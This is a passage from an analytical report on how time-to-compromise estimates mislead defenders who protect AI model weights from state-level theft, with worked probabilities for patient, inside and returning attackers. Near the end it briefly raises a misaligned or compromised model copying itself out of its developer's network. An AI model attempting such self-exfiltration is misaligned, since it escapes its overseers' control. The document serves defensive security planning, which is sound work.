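| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 | A year | $10 million | State resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | State resources, and access developed over decades |

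The times in the table are how long each team works, so they are inputs, like the budget, rather than times to compromise. The last column matters more for a timing model because the worked example assumes that the attacker always starts outside the network. That assumption suits the outsiders in OC1 to OC3 but fits OC5 poorly, since an OC5 attacker may begin with access that its state acquired years earlier.

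RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, who were asked to rate how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use that method. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers.

These scores share a weakness with fixed step times. Each score covers a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each operation had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeded would be about 40%. The scores also include the attacker's willingness to use a method, given its costs and risks. A new defence can change that willingness, so a developer who plans with levels instead of days still has to account for the attacker's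 choices.

RAND's scheme has since been extended to other assets and to more detailed designs. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. An attacker who finds the weights too slow to steal could go after the insights instead, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A time-to-compromise estimate for the weights would not account for that theft.

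For SL5, the top security level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with limited connectivity and fixed software, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires measures far beyond what private firms can provide. The most detailed proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

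Developers' policies also describe attackers by type. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. It recommends that every developer with such AI make a strong argument that theft of its weights will not significantly help even users backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. RAND defines SL4 as likely to stop most standard operations by leading states, and SL5 as the level meant for their top-priority operations.

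Anthropic does not commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for that point includes ambitious research projects on defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched them. Anthropic says that an earlier version of the policy judged a lower standard, ASL-3, by whether it protected weights against non-state attackers. For one of the thresholds where it still relies on ASL-3 protections, Anthropic now says that it cannot make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

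### Four decisions and the direction of error

A developer might use the worked example, with mean times of 180 days for entry and 20 days for theft, to make four planning decisions. Each of the four attacker behaviours would distort the answers in the directions shown here.

| Decision | Attacker waits | Attacker is already inside | Attacker returns after discovery | Attacker uses the defender's schedule |
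|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking controls | Undervalues slowing the theft | Overvalues slowing entry | Overvalues detection | Undervalues unpredictable timing |
| Detection target | Stricter than necessary | Too lax | Too lax | Too lax |
| Time between resets | Shorter than necessary | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Period for which weights are "safe" | Too short before the awaited event, too long after it | Too long | Either, depending on the model | Too long |

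If the developer ranks controls by the probability of theft within a year, slowing entry looks far better than slowing the theft. Doubling the mean entry time to 360 days lowers the probability from 85% to 62%, while doubling the mean theft time to 40 days lowers it only to 83%. But the two controls are about equally good against the attacker who waits for a new model on day 300, and slowing entry doesn't help against an attacker who is already inside. For the attacker who waits, the chance of theft in the 30 days after the model is ready falls from 64% to 46% with slower entry and to 44% with slower theft.

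A model that ends the attack at the first discovery makes detection look more effective than it is. In the earlier example of a returning attacker, that assumption lowered the estimated chance of theft within a year from 71% to 29%. A model also can't show the value of randomising resets if its attacker doesn't plan around the reset schedule.

The developer might set a detection target that no more than 10% of intruders complete a theft before discovery. If discovery happens at a constant rate, it must then take no more than 2.2 days on average. An attacker who comes back twice has three chances and a 27% probability of succeeding at least once. To keep that total at 10%, the developer would have to discover intruders within about 17 hours on average. An intruder who has already studied the network and needs only five days for the theft would succeed 31% of the time against the 2.2-day target.

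An average response time also obscures when alarms go unanswered. Suppose staff respond within an hour during the week but don't respond at all between Friday evening and Monday morning. The average response time is about half a day, and a theft that begins at a random time has a 2% chance of finishing before anyone responds, compared with 12% for one that begins on Friday evening.

Waiting has the opposite effect on the detection target. If defenders find idle intruders as quickly as active ones, an attacker who waits inside for a month before starting the theft will almost certainly have been found and removed by then. Even if idle intruders are almost impossible to detect, the theft still exposes them at the usual rate, so their chance of success is at most the planned 10%.

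The same split appears when the developer chooses how often to reset credentials. Suppose every reset removes the attacker, who then has to get in again. The worked example gives a 7.6% chance of theft within 30 days, so the developer might accept a reset every 30 days. That chance rises to 25% if the attacker has learned enough to get back in in 45 days on average. It rises to 78% if the reset misses the attacker's access, or if the attacker knows the reset date and has prepared a way in for the following day.

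Over a year, resetting credentials every 30 days leaves the baseline attacker with a 61% chance of theft. The waiting attacker's chance is only 15%, because the reset on day 300 removes its access just as the new model becomes available. The nine earlier resets make no difference to this attacker, which did not plan to steal anything before then. A developer worried only about the new model could therefore have reset credentials less often before that model was ready.

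Developers are probably most tempted to use a time-to-compromise figure to claim that their weights are safe for a certain period. In the worked example, the probability of theft stays below 10% for 36 days, so a developer could say with 90% confidence that its weights are safe for about five weeks. If there is a 20% chance that the attacker is already inside, that period falls to less than 12 days.

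The developer would also be wrong to repeat the claim later. If it somehow knew that no theft had occurred for a year, the risk would stay below 10% for the next 19 days, not 36, because the attacker has had a year to get in. For the waiting attacker, the original claim is too cautious for the first 300 days and far too optimistic after that.

Thiergart and colleagues allow six months for switching to SL5, and a developer might still want a time-to-compromise figure to judge whether its weights are likely to be stolen before the switch is complete. The worked example gives a 59% chance of theft within 180 days. But an attacker who learns of the switch has a reason to hurry, or to use access it has been saving, so the decision to improve security can change the probability on which the developer based it.

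If the attacker has to break back in each time they are discovered and removed, a model that omits discovery underestimates the safe period, and a model in which discovery ends the attack overestimates it.

### A limit that does not depend on the attacker's plans

The draft SL5 standard uses time more safely. Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that limits how much data can leave the isolated area that holds the weights. Developers would set the limit low enough that stealing the weights is infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The draft does not specify the exact limits.

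The minimum time for a theft through that connection is the size of the weights divided by the data rate. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware allows one megabit per second. Copying them then takes at least

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10⁶ bits per second) = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or 185 days. If ordinary traffic uses 90% of the connection, a thief who can use only the remainder needs about five years. These figures are invented, but the calculation needs no theory of how the attacker behaves. A patient attacker cannot copy the file faster than an impatient one.

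This minimum covers only one part of the attack, and a planner could still misuse it. The period starts when copying starts, which may be long before anyone notices. The minimum also assumes that the thief must use that connection, and Thiergart and colleagues treat physical theft and insiders as separate dangers. A team that can stay for years can easily wait 185 days, so the developer would still have to discover the copying or replace the model with a better one within that period. Thiergart and colleagues also say in their draft that developers need other controls if the weights are not much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

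### Do comparisons survive when the numbers do not?

Modellers have a good reply to much of this. Arnold and colleagues recommend their method for comparisons, such as finding which step matters most if a system needs protection for one month. They also describe a case in which the start of the attacks is fairly predictable. When a company releases a new operating system, many attackers begin looking for weaknesses at once, and the company wants to know how quickly it must fix them.

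A comparison can still be correct when the rates are badly wrong. Suppose the developer in the worked example removes intruders in two ways. An alarm triggered by signs of entry detects a new intruder after 40 days on average, and stolen access also expires after 40 days on average. Both times are exponentially distributed, and an intruder who is removed never returns. The developer can make only one improvement, either cutting the average time to detect an entry to 10 days or cutting the average life of access to 20 days. Shortening access is realistic, since Anthropic planned in 2024 to replace standing access to its weights with temporary permissions.

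The alarm checks for recent entries, so suppose it cannot detect an attacker who got in long ago. That attacker keeps its access until that access expires.

| Improvement | New attacker, theft within a year | Attacker already inside, theft within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 67% |
| Faster detection of entry | 25% | 67% |
| Shorter-lived access | 34% | 50% |

Against a new attacker, faster detection is better than shorter-lived access. With faster detection, the developer removes new intruders at a total rate of 12.5% per day, compared with 7.5% with shorter-lived access, so more of them are gone before they finish the theft. This would still be true if theft took five or 40 days on average instead of 20, or if the 180 days for entry were wrong. For this attacker, the modellers are right that a ranking can be reliable even if nobody believes the percentages.

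Against an attacker already inside, the ranking reverses, and no adjustment to the speed of entry or theft would have revealed this. The developer's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is that an attacker is already inside. Over a year, faster detection is better if that probability is below 37%. Over 90 days, the threshold falls to 19%, because a new attacker will often still be outside and the one already inside accounts for more of the risk. The ranking of steps in the Stuxnet example also depended on the date.

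The second column also depends on the attacker not renewing its access before it expires. If the attacker does renew it, as Volt Typhoon seems to have done at some victims, neither improvement removes the attacker. The developer would then need a third control, such as searching for long-term intruders, and comparing only the first two improvements would not reveal that need.

A what-if comparison is most reliable when the attacker's speed is the only uncertainty, and less reliable when it is unclear where the attacker starts or how it responds to the control. Modellers can test a different starting state by making one change to the initial distribution α and rerunning the comparison. They can test a response by extending the timing model so that the attacker can renew its access. If the ranking stays the same in every run, the developer has a much better reason to trust it.

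### What AI-run intrusions change

AI systems that carry out intrusions would shorten the work in an attack much more than the delays an attacker chooses. Suppose such a system did everything in the worked example ten times as fast, so that entry took 18 days on average and theft took two. The chance of theft within 30 days would rise from 7.6% to 79%. For the attacker who waits for a new model on day 300, the chance of theft before that day would still be zero, but the chance of stealing the model in the first two days after it was ready would rise from 8% to 63%.

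A theft that takes a human team 20 eight-hour days is 160 hours of work, so an AI system working around the clock at the same pace would finish it in less than a week. Copies of the system could also try several routes at once, which is what an OR gate represents. But the copies may share an unknown difficulty and fail for the same reasons, so the chance that at least one succeeds could be lower than if their attempts were independent.

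Defenders can use AI as well. If discovery and theft both become ten times as fast, an intruder's chance of finishing before discovery stays the same, since it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But waiting becomes much riskier: an idle intruder whom defenders would discover after 400 days on average has a 78% chance of staying undiscovered for 100 days, and an 8% chance if defenders search ten times as fast. The new model will not arrive any sooner, so an attacker who wants it might have to enter later or accept a greater risk of losing access. Faster work on both sides could therefore make long waits less common, if searches for quiet intruders improve as much as the attacks do.

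Existing tests of AI systems measure ability more than attack times. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested systems on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Small improvements at each step have a large effect over a chain that long. If every step had to succeed at the first attempt, a system with a 95% chance at each step would complete the chain 19% of the time, and one with a 99% chance would complete it 72% of the time. An analyst who fitted a rate to the weaker system would soon be far too optimistic about defence. Neither figure shows when a real attacker would begin, because a system in a test has no reason to wait for a better target or a quieter time.

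Rates from human attackers are likely to become outdated for the same reason. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of offensive tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. Nobody has established how to convert an increase in task length into an increase in speed, but if step times did halve at that pace, a rate measured a year ago would already be too low by a factor of about four. Expert scores have a similar problem. RAND cautions that its scores describe current feasibility, which might change substantially.

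AI also adds a new kind of attacker, a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues count this as a form of insider threat. The developer already runs the model inside its network, so a time to compromise that begins with entry from outside does not apply to it.

### Reporting the figures

A developer or consultant who still wants to publish a time-to-compromise figure can prevent the worst misunderstandings by stating when the count starts and whether it measures calendar days or days of work. "200 days" might run from the attacker's first interest in the company, its first action against the company, or its entry into the network. For a state team, the starting point should also account for earlier work on other targets, because a team that has already built its tools may need much less time for the next target than for the first. RAND similarly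 points out that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to the cost of using it again, because states maintain and reuse such capabilities.

A single figure should also give way to a range over attacker strategies, with separate results for an attacker already inside. This is what such a report could look like for the worked example without resets or discovery, with a new model due on day 300:

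| Attacker | Theft within 30 days | Theft within a year | First theft in the 30 days after day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, steals as soon as possible | 7.6% | 85% | 3% |
| Outside, waits for the new model | 0% | 82% | 64% |
| Inside, steals as soon as possible | 78% | Over 99% | Practically 0% |
| Inside, waits for the new model | 0% | 96% | 78% |

The one-year figures are all between 82% and 100%, so they hardly depend on the attacker's plans. The 30-day figures range from 0% to 78%, depending mostly on whether an attacker is already inside and what that attacker wants, and much less on the speed of entry. A developer concerned about the next month could therefore pay to search for intruders before paying for more precise estimates of step times.

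These four rows do not cover every strategy. Modelling an attacker who responds to the developer's monitoring requires the kind of worst-case calculation described in the previous section, and modelling one who returns after discovery requires a model that includes discovery. The report should list the strategies it leaves out and, for each rate, give the date of the data and whether it came from people or AI systems. It should also give the number of attackers it covers. If four independent teams each had a 7.6% chance of theft within 30 days, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27%.

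Separate rows also let readers weight each row using their own judgement about things the analyst cannot measure, such as the chance that an attacker is already inside. Readers can then debate the weights, which a single average would hide.
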